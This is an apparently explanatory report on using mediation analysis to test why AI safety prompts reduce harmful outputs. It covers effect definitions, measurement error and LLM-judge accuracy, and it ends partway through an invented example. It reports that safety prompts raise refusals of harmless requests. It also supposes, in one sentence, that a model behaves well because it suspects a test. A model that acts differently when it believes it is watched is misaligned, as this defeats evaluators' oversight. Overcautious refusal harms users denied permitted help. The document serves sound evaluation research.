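# Mediation analysis of AI safety interventions: how to test why an intervention changes model outputs

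## What mediation analysis asks about a safety intervention

Mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for finding out how a cause produces its effect. The analyst divides an effect, usually one measured in an experiment, into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that reaches the outcome by other routes. For example, an epidemiologist might ask how much of the reduction in heart attacks from quitting smoking is due to lower blood pressure. The same methods apply to large language models, where the cause is a safety intervention: a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message), extra training, or a safety role assigned to one agent in a team.

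Suppose an evaluator adds a safety prompt to a chat model, and the average harmfulness score of its replies to harmful requests falls. Any of three explanations would fit this result. The model may now detect the harm in more of the requests. It may detect no more harm than before but refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Or the prompt may lead it to treat the conversation as a test and behave well for that reason.

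*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety prompts make models better at recognizing harmful questions or more likely to refuse questions in general. The study used eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of criminal evidence and how to dispose of recycling. The researchers then compared each model's internal state at the end of the question, with and without a safety prompt. The states for harmful and harmless questions were already separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. The prompts shifted the states for both kinds of question in a direction where refusals are more frequent. One prompt reduced orca-2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2% and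 raised its refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 4%. Llama-2-chat complied with no harmful questions with or without that prompt, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 4% to 21% when the prompt was added. These are small models of an earlier generation, and the claim that recognition did not improve rests largely on reading plots.

Newer models give a similar picture. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined 13 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although they tried the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. They borrowed signal detection theory, which counts the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F they computed two quantities:

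d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first quantity, discriminability, rises when refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, the criterion, falls when the model refuses more readily regardless of the request. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced vague system prompts with explicit ones that included a rule for doubtful cases, the mean criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while mean discriminability did not change significantly (2.36 to 2.41). Those averages correspond to refusal rates rising from roughly 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from just under 5% to about 6% for safe ones. An evaluator who looked only at the unsafe requests would have seen a real gain but would have had no grounds for attributing it to better recognition.

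Discriminability does not show what happened to recognition, because it is calculated from the refusals themselves. Gupta and Tanwisuth state that they did not directly measure whether a model can recognise a harmful request. A model could recognise the harm and comply anyway, and *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a paper on how models respond to suicidal users, cites earlier work for the view that recognition and refusal are separable processes. To test whether a prompt changes replies by changing recognition, an evaluator has to score recognition separately from the reply and then estimate how much of the change in the reply is due to the change in recognition.

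### Why the route matters

Evaluations cover a sample of requests, and operators care about the requests outside it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) retells an old example that shows why predicting an intervention's effect beyond the sample depends on knowing how it works. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, which varies between populations. The direct biological effect does not depend on that, so a researcher can apply it to a new population with more confidence.

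A safety prompt raises the same issue, because a single overall score is compatible with several explanations of why the prompt works. If the prompt helps the model recognize harm, the gain should be large on requests whose harm the model tends to overlook and small on requests whose harm it recognizes without the prompt. If the prompt makes the model more reluctant in general, the gain should extend to requests whose harm the model never notices, and the model will also refuse more harmless questions. If the gain depends on the model suspecting a test, it may disappear in ordinary use.

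A mechanism that explains an effect in one setting is a good hypothesis for another, but it still needs to be tested there. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) applied mediation analysis to teams of AI agents, which often built less safe software than a single agent given the same job. The analysis tested whether lapses of responsibility inside the team, such as nobody testing the finished system, explained the difference. When the task was to build a classifier for sepsis, these lapses accounted for most of the gap. When it was to build a news recommender, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

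Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Gupta and Tanwisuth ran this kind of analysis, though both asked about mechanism. It is uncertain how many other safety evaluations have included one.

### The variables and how they connect

The method uses five variables. X is the intervention, which the evaluator sets to 1 (on) or 0 (off). M is the mediator, the intermediate measure through which the intervention is thought to act. Here it is a score for how far the model recognised the harm. Y is the outcome, the harmfulness of the reply. W is a moderator, a feature of the prompt, model or user that changes the size of an effect. U is a mediator-outcome confounder, a common cause of M and Y.

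A mediation diagram has three arrows. The arrow from X to M is the a-path, the effect of X on M. The arrow from M to Y is the b-path, the effect of M on Y with the intervention held fixed. The arrow from X to Y is the direct effect, a name that can mislead because it covers every route from X to Y that avoids M. If M is recognition, the direct effect includes any influence through general reluctance to answer or suspicion of a test, and the analysis cannot tell these apart unless the evaluator measures them too.

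U has arrows to M and Y, but none to X if the evaluator assigned the intervention at random. W fits less neatly into a causal diagram. By convention, its arrow points at one of the other arrows to show that W makes that effect stronger or weaker.

Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, urged researchers not to use the words "moderator" and "mediator" interchangeably. A mediator is a variable through which an intervention has its effect, so the intervention has to change it, as when adding a safety prompt changes the recognition score. A moderator is a variable that the size of the effect depends on. For example, a safety prompt might have a larger effect on requests in English than on requests in Welsh. The language of the request, which the prompt does not change, would then be a moderator.

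A confounder can bias the estimate of the b-path, the effect of recognition on the reply. For example, a blatant request is easy to recognise as harmful, but the model may also have met thousands like it in safety training and refuse them out of something like habit, regardless of whether it recognises the harm. High recognition scores will then go together with harmless replies even if recognition has no effect on the reply, and an analyst who has not measured blatancy will overestimate the effect of recognition. Randomly assigning the prompt keeps blatancy from biasing the estimate of the prompt's total effect, because blatant requests are equally likely to appear with or without the prompt. The b-path estimate can still be biased because the recognition scores were not randomly assigned.

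Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, use the name "causal mediation analysis" for a related technique in which the mediator is usually a component of the network. For example, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, run a model on a harmful prompt, replace the activations of one component with those recorded on a nearly identical harmless prompt, and measure how far the model's output probabilities move. In such experiments, the researcher sets the mediator. In the evaluations this report covers, the mediator is a score of what the model did or wrote, and most of the statistical difficulty arises because the evaluator normally observes the mediator without setting it.

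### Defining the effects

The usual way to define "the part that passes through M" exactly is with potential-outcomes notation, which has a symbol for what would happen under each condition, including conditions that did not occur. For a given request, M(1) is the recognition score with the safety prompt on, and M(0) is the score with it off. Y(1) and Y(0) are the harmfulness of the reply in the same two conditions. Y(x, m) is the harmfulness the reply would have if the evaluator set the prompt to x and could also set recognition to m.

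These can be nested, so Y(1, M(0)) is the harmfulness of the reply with the prompt on but recognition held at the level it would have with the prompt off. The four effects are as follows, where E is the average over requests.

| Effect | Notation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The change in harmfulness when the evaluator switches the prompt on and lets recognition follow |
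| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The change when the prompt goes on but each request keeps the recognition score it would have had without it |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The change when the prompt stays off but each request gets the recognition score the prompt would have given it |
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | The change when the prompt goes on while the evaluator forces recognition to the same value m for every request |

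*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) defined the pure direct effect counterfactually. Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect and extended the approach to effects along any chosen set of paths. The regression approach to mediation is older and was popularized by Baron and Kenny, whose sequence of regressions became standard in psychology.

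The natural effects are hard to estimate because they depend on combinations that never occur. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, but an evaluator can send the same request to a model in two fresh conversations, one with the prompt and one without. Apart from the randomness in the model's sampling, the evaluator can then observe M(0), M(1), Y(0) and Y(1) for that request, but not Y(1, M(0)), because no ordinary run combines the prompt with the recognition score that occurs without it. Robins and Greenland showed that even in a randomised crossover trial, where each subject goes through both conditions, direct and indirect effects cannot be separated without special assumptions.

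The controlled direct effect is easier to identify in principle than the natural effects, because an experimenter who can randomise both X and M can estimate it. Pearl describes it as prescriptive because it predicts what the intervention would do under a policy that fixes the mediator. For example, if an operator plans to add a separate classifier that tells the model whenever a request is harmful, the controlled direct effect at a high value of m approximates what the safety prompt would still add. The natural effects are for attribution, meaning how much of a change that has already happened came through recognition. There is no controlled indirect effect. An analyst could hold the prompt fixed and move recognition from one value to another, but Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges in Statistics* that the result can differ from zero even when the intervention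 does not affect the mediator.

One would like the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. As the table defines them, they do so when the relationships are linear and the mediator has the same effect on the outcome whether the intervention is on or off. Otherwise there is a remainder:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))]

The remainder can be as large as the total effect. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. He recovers when given the drug, so the total effect is the whole recovery. The natural direct effect is zero because he takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone does not cure him either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, and the remainder equals the total effect. A safety prompt could easily behave like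 this if it both helps the model notice harm and instructs it to refuse once it does, and neither part works without the other.

Authors add the remainder to either the direct or the indirect effect. Cinelli and colleagues define the direct effect with the mediator at M(1) instead of M(0), which makes the sum exact and counts the aspirin patient's recovery as entirely direct. Other authors keep the direct effect as defined in the table and measure the indirect effect with the intervention on, as E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))], which counts the same recovery as entirely indirect. Both approaches are legitimate, but an evaluator who reports that a certain share of a safety gain "went through recognition" should say which definition they used, unless there is reason to think that the prompt and recognition do not interact.

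### A running example

In this invented example, an evaluator collects 100 different harmful requests. The evaluator sends 50 of them, chosen at random, to a chat model with a safety prompt, and the other 50 to the same model without one. For each request, the evaluator records two scores. The harm-recognition score M runs from 0 (no sign that the model recognised the harm) to 10 (full recognition). The score Y rates the harmfulness of the reply from 0 to 100.

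| Invented data | Requests | Mean recognition (M) | Mean harmfulness (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt off (X = 0) | 50 | 3 | 45 |
| Safety prompt on (X = 1) | 50 | 5 | 31 |

Because the prompt was assigned to requests at random, the difference between the mean harmfulness scores estimates the total effect as 31 − 45 = −14 points, a reduction in harm. Recognition rose by 2 points in the same experiment, but this doesn't show that the rise in recognition caused the reduction in harm. The table would look the same if the prompt had raised recognition and separately made the model less willing to answer.

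## Choosing the intermediate measure and designing the evaluation

The running example used a ready-made harm-recognition score, but in a real evaluation researchers must decide what counts as recognition and when to measure it. The analysis cannot check those choices afterwards. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, stress that statistics generally cannot distinguish a mediator from a moderator or a confounder, so researchers have to settle a variable's role in advance from subject knowledge. That role can depend on when the variable is measured. A recognition score from a separate run without the safety prompt measures how obvious the harm is to that model, so it could be a moderator. A score from the run that produces the reply, with the prompt on or off as assigned, could be a mediator instead.

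A candidate mediator has to pass four tests:

- It comes before the outcome. An explanation that the model writes after its reply cannot have caused the reply.
- The intervention can change it, which rules out fixed features of the request.
- It has a meaningful value in both arms, with the intervention on and with it off.
- It is not the outcome under another name. If M is "the model decided to refuse" and Y is the harmfulness of the reply, nearly the whole effect will pass through M, and the evaluator will have learned only that refusals do less harm than compliance.

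Researchers often fail to meet the timing requirement. Schuler and colleagues cite one review in which over half of the mediation studies had measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. In another review, only about a quarter of 206 analyses in psychology and psychiatry had measured the cause, the mediator and the outcome in that order.

### The usual candidates

For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the obvious intermediate measure is a rating of that reasoning by an LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts or outputs. The reasoning comes before the reply, and a safety prompt can change it. The evaluator should make the model reason both with and without the safety prompt. Otherwise, if the prompt tells the model to consider possible harms before answering, the model may write no reasoning when the prompt is off, and a recognition score of 0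 would then mean that there was no text to rate, rather than that the model failed to recognize the harm. Reasoning also tends to end in a decision to refuse or comply, which reveals the outcome, so the judge should rate only whether the text identifies the harm, ideally after the evaluator has removed the decision. Even then, the model may write about harm without that text influencing its reply, and a safety prompt that mentions harm makes such writing more likely.

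A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's internal activations, so it does not rely on what the model writes. Taking the reading at the end of the request ensures that it precedes the reply and gives a value for every request in both arms. But the safety prompt also changes the activations, and a probe trained without the prompt might show a rise in "recognition" that is really the general shift towards refusal that Zheng and colleagues observed. Evaluators can check for this by running the probe on harmless requests with the prompt on, where the readings should not rise. Probes also require access to activations, which outside evaluators of proprietary models rarely have.

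Mediators taken from the log of an agent's actions, such as whether a coding agent tested its software before releasing it, need less interpretation, and timestamps show whether they came before the outcome. However, if the harm score deducts points for untested software, the mediator M is part of the outcome Y. If the intervention gives the agent a testing tool, no agent in the other arm can run the tests, so the data can't show how testing would affect the outcome without the intervention. The outcome can also prevent the mediator from occurring, as when an agent deletes the project before it would have tested it. The evaluator can avoid this last problem by measuring M at a moment that every run reaches before any harm is possible.

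When the outcome is something a user does, such as acting on wrong medical advice, the mediator may be the user's reported trust in the model. Questionnaires usually come at the end of a session, when users know what they did and may adjust their answers to fit. The evaluator should instead ask about trust after the user has read the advice but before the user acts, and do so in both arms, because the question itself may make people more careful. Asking "How often do you think this assistant is right?" is safer than asking "How likely are you to follow this advice?", which is too close to the outcome.

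### Assigning the intervention and counting units

The running example is unpaired because each request went to the model under only one condition. In a paired design, all 100 requests would go to the model under both conditions. Pairing works well for chat models, but a person who has read a safety warning can't then be tested as if they hadn't, so studies of users usually assign each person to one condition.

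Pairing takes the differences between requests out of the comparison, which makes the a-path and the total effect more precise. It also helps with the b-path. For each request the evaluator can compute the change in recognition, ΔM, and the change in harmfulness, ΔY, and fit

ΔY = c′ + b ΔM + error

where the intercept c′ estimates the direct effect, provided that b is the same in both conditions and the changes have no common cause. If a fixed feature of the request, such as its blatancy, adds the same amount to harmfulness in both conditions, it drops out of ΔY. If blatancy also changes how strongly the model responds to the safety prompt, it doesn't drop out and can still bias b.

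Models usually sample their replies at random, so the same request may produce a refusal once and compliance the next time. Repeating each request averages some of this out. For n requests with k samples each, the variance of an arm's mean score is

σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(nk)

where σ²(between) is the variance between requests and σ²(within) the variance between samples of one request. Take an invented arm with 50 requests, a between-request variance of 300 and a within-request variance of 100. One sample per request gives a variance of 8, and ten samples per request reduce it only to 6.2. For the same cost as those ten samples, 500 different requests with one sample each would give 0.8. New requests are therefore the better purchase where the evaluator can find them. Repeats have another use, though: the evaluator can compare runs of one request in which the model recognised the harm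 with runs in which it did not. For that, M and Y must stay linked within each run, so the evaluator should not average them first.

The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator assigned at random. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) randomised 79 medical and nursing students to one of two designs of AI writing assistant, and each student completed two tasks. That gives 79 units, not 158, for estimating the effect of the design, because two pieces by the same student resemble each other. Ten responses sampled for one request also count as one unit, as do the turns of one conversation, and a bootstrap has to resample them together.

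Before running anything, the evaluator should record each request's topic, explicitness, language and difficulty, since any of these may confound the b-path. People who see only the request should rate its explicitness. The safety prompt could change the length of the model's reasoning, and Schuler and colleagues warn that adjusting for such a variable as if it were a baseline feature biases the direct effect.

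The evaluator should also commit to one mediator and one statistical model in advance. A language model offers unusually many candidate mediators, because there are dozens of layers to probe and any number of rubrics to give a judge. If an evaluator tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, and none is related to the reply, the chance that at least one appears to have a b-path is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A written plan should name the measure, the judge, the covariates and the form of the regression, including whether the effect of M may differ between the arms. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* (Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues, 2016) gives allowing it to differ as the recommended default. The evaluator can try out rubrics and layers on a separate set of requests.

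### Random error in the mediator

Suppose the judge's recognition scores are noisy but fair. The recorded score is the true score plus an error:

M* = M + ε

Here ε averages zero and has no connection with the intervention, the outcome, true recognition or any confounder. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. In a linear model it biases the b-path towards zero and leaves the a-path identified, as *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) explains. The estimated b-path is

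b* = λb, with λ = Var(M | X) / [Var(M | X) + Var(ε)]

The within-arm reliability, λ, is the share of the variance in recorded scores within one arm that reflects true differences in recognition. Noise makes the recorded scores vary more without making the replies vary more, so a one-point difference between two recorded scores corresponds, on average, to a difference of only λ points in true recognition.

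Suppose the true b in the running example is −5, so each extra point of recognition lowers harmfulness by 5 points. If the judge's reliability is 0.7, the analysis will give the following results, apart from sampling error.

| Invented data | True value | Estimate with reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| a-path | 2 | 2 |
| b-path | −5 | −3.5 |
| Indirect effect | −10 | −7 |
| Direct effect | −4 | −7 |
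| Total effect | −14 | −14 |
| Share mediated | 71% | 50% |

The evaluator would conclude that half the safety gain bypasses recognition, when less than a third does. Reliabilities around this level are common. Schuler and colleagues give the example of a scale with a reliability of 0.80, which is often considered acceptable but makes the estimated indirect effect about 20% too small.

Collecting more data does not correct for measurement error. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, simulated genetic data in which the whole effect passed through the mediator, then added measurement error. With 200 observations, their model-selection method correctly found full mediation in 41% of datasets and wrongly chose partial mediation in 39%. With 5,000 observations, the rate of choosing partial mediation rose to as much as 88%, because a larger sample gives more confidence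 in the distorted pattern.

In the same simulations, measurement error could also make an unrelated variable look like a mediator, but only when there was error in X, the genetic variant. An evaluator knows exactly whether the safety prompt was on, so independent random error in M cannot create a b-path by itself. But Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) showed in *Random measurement error* that when confounders are noisy too, an estimate can be too large or too small. For example, if the ratings of explicitness are poor, adjusting for them removes only part of the confounding, and the b-path may look too strong.

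Misclassifying a yes-or-no mediator, such as "recognised the harm", has much the same effect as noise in a scale. Schuler and colleagues report that the estimated indirect effect will then usually lie between zero and its true value, and the estimated direct effect between its true value and the total effect. *Causation, mediation and explanation* extends the idea of misclassification to include measuring the wrong thing. A judge may rate with perfect consistency whether the reasoning contains the word "harmful" and still be a poor measure of recognition.

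Pairing makes random error a bigger problem because the difference between two noisy scores contains both errors, while much of the true score cancels. If scores have a reliability of 0.7 and the same spread in both conditions, and the two scores for a request correlate at 0.5, then the reliability of the difference is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. With that reliability, a true b of −5 would appear as −2.

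When the evaluator knows the reliability and the relationships are linear, the correction is easy. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) divides the estimated indirect effect by the reliability, then subtracts the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. In the running example, the corrected indirect effect is −7/0.7 = −10, and the corrected direct effect is −14 − (−10) = −4. The correction requires the within-arm reliability. Pooling the arms counts the gap created by the safety prompt as true variation, which raises the reliability and makes the correction too small. Adjusting for covariates lowers the reliability of the remaining variation, because covariates absorb true differences in recognition but none of the noise.

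Evaluators can also reduce the measurement error itself by averaging the scores of two judges. If the judges' errors are independent and each judge has a reliability of 0.7, the average has a reliability of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, which would move the estimated b from −3.5 to −4.1. Schuler and colleagues add that the uncorrected estimate, though biased, is sometimes more precise and so may give a more powerful test of whether an indirect effect exists. Few researchers take any of these steps. Most of the 13 epidemiological studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed did not examine the bias from error in the mediator.

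### Errors that create a path from nothing

Random error at least errs in a known direction. A judge who knows the outcome can produce an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the judge reads the whole transcript, including the reply, and marks recognition down whenever the reply is harmful, reasoning that a model which had seen the harm would have refused. The recorded score is then

M* = M + δY + ε

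with δ below zero. Take an invented case, separate from the running example, in which the safety prompt lowers harmfulness by 10 points without touching recognition, and recognition has no effect on replies. Within each arm, harmfulness has a standard deviation of 10, and M + ε has a variance of 3. The judge takes off 0.1 points of recognition for each point of harmfulness. The on arm's recognition scores come out 1 point higher, because its replies are less harmful. The estimated b-path is the covariance of M* and Y within an arm divided by the variance of M*, which is −10/(3 + 1) = −2.5. The analysis gives an indirect effect of −2.5 points, a quarter of the total, and all of it comes from the judge's guesswork. The annotator in Srinivasan and colleagues' study of agent teams knew the outcome in this way.

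A similar problem arises when one judge scores both M and Y, even in separate calls. Judges have tastes in style. If a judge takes an apologetic tone as a sign of good character, it will give apologetic transcripts higher recognition and lower harmfulness than they deserve. With e as the error in M and f as the error in Y, the estimated b-path becomes

b* = [b Var(M | X) + Cov(e, f | X)] / Var(M* | X)

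Even if the true b is zero, a negative covariance between the errors produces a negative b-path estimate. The a-path estimate is unbiased only if the intervention doesn't change the features of the output that sway the judge, and a safety prompt may well make the model more apologetic. By contrast, random error in a continuous Y that is unrelated to everything else only makes the estimates less precise.

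Dividing by the reliability does not correct either problem, so the evaluator has to prevent them. The judge of recognition should receive the request and the reasoning without the reply, and the judge of harmfulness should receive the request and the reply without the reasoning. The material given to both judges should not reveal whether the safety prompt was on, which means removing any passage where the model refers to its instructions. The judges should come from different model families, since two copies of one model are likely to share biases even with different rubrics. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety intervention for audio-language models, gives an example of blinding in its human check, where annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the model, the defence condition or the LLM judge's verdict.

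### How accurate LLM judges are

Published accuracy figures vary too much for an evaluator to rely on one from another study. In the *SARSteer* check, the judge agreed with the annotators on 90.8% of responses, but it mislabeled 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* infers that its reported safety gain is, if anything, an underestimate. That is right if the judge errs at the same rate with and without the intervention. But the false alarms came from safe responses that mentioned a dangerous topic, so an intervention that only stopped the model from mentioning the topic would remove false alarms and look more effective than it was.

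Other judges err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by as much as twenty to one without worked examples in its instructions and by about five to one with them. One judge's safety filter also disproportionately blocked it from scoring misaligned replies. Dropping the unscored cases would remove many of the worst replies, probably more from the arm without the safety prompt, and make the intervention look weaker.

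A weak judge can also agree with human annotators on a high percentage of cases when most cases have the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 77.9% to 86.8% of labels for 100 counselling dialogues. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.327 to 0.387.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst figures. It compared four widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of models under attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, one judge was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by topic, and averaging the judges did not solve the problem because they tended to fail on the same replies. The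 labelled replies were harder to judge than ordinary output, because another judge had already flagged them all as harmful, and none of the four judges is a current frontier model. The variation still matters more for mediation analysis than the average does, because a judge that is less accurate on some topics or models than on others is unlikely to produce the independent noise that the simple correction assumes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that judges disagreed more on some criteria and harms than on others.

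Newer judges look better in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali requests in which Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both scored 15,822 responses. They rated 53.6% and 50.0% of the responses unsafe, respectively, with a kappa of 0.787, and the unsafe rates they gave each model correlated at 0.989. This agreement is some reassurance for comparisons of averages, such as the total effect, although it doesn't show that the judges are accurate. Estimating the b-path is more demanding because it depends on the scores of individual runs, where the two judges disagreed more often. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) similarly points out that when an AI has extracted the medical data, agreement on an overall survival curve does not guarantee correct regression coefficients.

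### Correcting scores with a human-labelled subsample

An evaluator who has people label some of the runs can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. For a yes-or-no outcome, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that dates from 1978. Let p be the share of replies that the judge calls harmful, q₁ the share of truly harmful replies it gets right, and q₀ the share of truly harmless replies it gets right. The corrected share of harmful replies is

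θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The counts in *SARSteer* give q₁ = 183/186 ≈ 0.98 and q₀ = 271/314 ≈ 0.86. In a hypothetical example, if a judge with these rates called 40% of replies harmful without a safety prompt and 20% with it, the corrected figures would be 31% and 7%, and the reduction would grow from 20 percentage points to nearly 24.

Lee and colleagues also derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. In simulations with q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9, 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

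*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general method that also handles continuous scores. The evaluator computes the estimate from the judge's scores on all the runs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled runs. If the judge's mean harmfulness score is 40 and people score the labelled replies 3 points higher than the judge does, the estimate is 43. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not make the inference invalid, as long as the judge's predictions are independent of the data used for the inference. Tuning the judge's rubric on the labelled runs breaks that condition and will make the confidence intervals too narrow.

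The mediator needs its own correction because it is a predictor in the outcome regression. In *regression calibration*, the evaluator uses the labelled runs to fit a model that predicts the human recognition score from the judge's score, the arm and the covariates, then replaces the judge's score with the prediction in every run. The method works for linear models when the judge's errors carry no extra information about the outcome, so blinding is still necessary. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the prediction-powered approach to machine-scored covariates, such as the mediator M.

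The choice of runs to label matters as much as the choice of formula. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of positive cases differs between the labelled set and the data under study, while the older formula stays unbiased if q₀ and q₁ stay the same. An effective intervention changes the share of harmful replies, so labelling runs from only one arm creates this mismatch. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate judges on human preferences, but warns that the method may not protect groups absent from the labelled data. The evaluator should therefore draw labelled runs at random within each arm, and within each language and topic that the analysis will compare.

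Using human labels alone is sometimes better than using them to correct a model judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of model replies. For all seven, correcting the judge gave an estimate no more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for correction to help. The running example has only 100 replies, so two people could score all of them for recognition and harmfulness in a few days, without seeing each other's scores.

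## Estimating the direct and indirect effects

Once every request has a recognition score and a harmfulness score, the evaluator fits two linear regressions. One predicts recognition from the intervention. The other predicts harmfulness from the intervention and recognition together. In the invented running example they come out as

M = 3 + 2X

Y = 60 − 4X − 5M

The safety prompt raises the mean recognition score from 3 to 5, so the a-path is 2. The regression estimates the b-path by comparing requests within the same arm. Each extra point of recognition goes with a reply that is 5 points less harmful on average, so the b-path is −5. The direct effect is −4.

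The *product method* estimates the indirect effect by multiplying the two paths. The prompt adds 2 points of recognition, and each point lowers the harmfulness score by 5, so the indirect effect is 2 × −5 = −10. Adding the direct effect of −4 gives a total effect of −14, which is the difference between the two arms' mean harmfulness scores (31 − 45).

The *difference method* starts from a regression of harmfulness on the prompt alone. Putting the first equation into the second gives

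Y = 60 − 4X − 5(3 + 2X) = 45 − 14X

When recognition enters the regression, the coefficient on X shrinks from −14 to −4. The shrinkage, −10, is the indirect effect.

The two methods agree exactly if every regression is linear and uses the same requests and covariates. *The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) points out that this follows from regression algebra. It holds for any three variables, even if a confounder produced the whole b-path or the causal arrows point the wrong way. Agreement is therefore no evidence of mediation. The estimate of −10 is a causal effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both recognition and harmfulness. When the methods disagree, it is usually because some requests had no recognition score and dropped out of one regression.

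### The causal steps

Baron and Kenny used such regressions as a series of tests. The researcher checks that the intervention predicts the outcome, that it predicts the mediator, and that the mediator predicts the outcome when the intervention is also in the regression. The coefficient on the intervention should be smaller in this last regression than in the regression without the mediator. If it is no longer significant, the researcher reports "full" mediation, and otherwise "partial" mediation.

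Later methodologists stopped requiring a significant total effect, and Kenny came to accept that mediation can exist without one. One reason is that the direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a safety prompt lists forbidden topics in detail. The list helps the model recognise harm, which lowers harmfulness by 10 points, but it also gives the model material to use in its replies, which raises harmfulness by 9. The total effect is −1, so an evaluator following the steps would stop at the first test and miss the two opposing effects. Finding them would be useful because a shorter list might keep most of the reduction in harmfulness and avoid most of the increase.

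The other reason is statistical power. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) reanalysed a randomised trial of job-search workshops for unemployed people. The proposed mediator was confidence in looking for work, and the outcome was depression on a five-point scale. The estimated indirect effect was −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.030 to −0.002. The total effect was larger, at −0.047, but its interval included zero, running from −0.120 to 0.023. The first step, which requires a significant total effect, would have ended the analysis even though the data contained some evidence of a very small indirect effect.

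The psychologist Andrew Hayes has also argued for abandoning the labels "full" and "partial". They depend on whether the direct effect is significant, which depends on the sample size. A direct effect of −3 points with a standard error of 2 is not significant, so it counts as full mediation. With four times as many requests, the standard error would be about 1, and the same −3 points would count as partial mediation. Researchers with small samples are therefore more likely to claim full mediation, which is the stronger result. Even a direct effect of exactly zero would not show that recognition is the only route, because two unmeasured routes may cancel each other out.

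### When the intervention changes the b-path

The regressions above assume that recognition has the same effect on the reply whether the prompt is on or off. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) calls this linear model without interaction the most widely used specification in mediation analysis. The assumption is doubtful for a safety prompt that tells the model to refuse whenever it notices harm.

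The following invented case is separate from the running example. Recognition and harmfulness are both yes-or-no.

| Invented data | Prompt off | Prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model recognises the harm | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a harmful reply without recognition | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a harmful reply with recognition | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the prompt off, the overall probability of a harmful reply is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44. With it on, the probability is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The total effect is −0.25.

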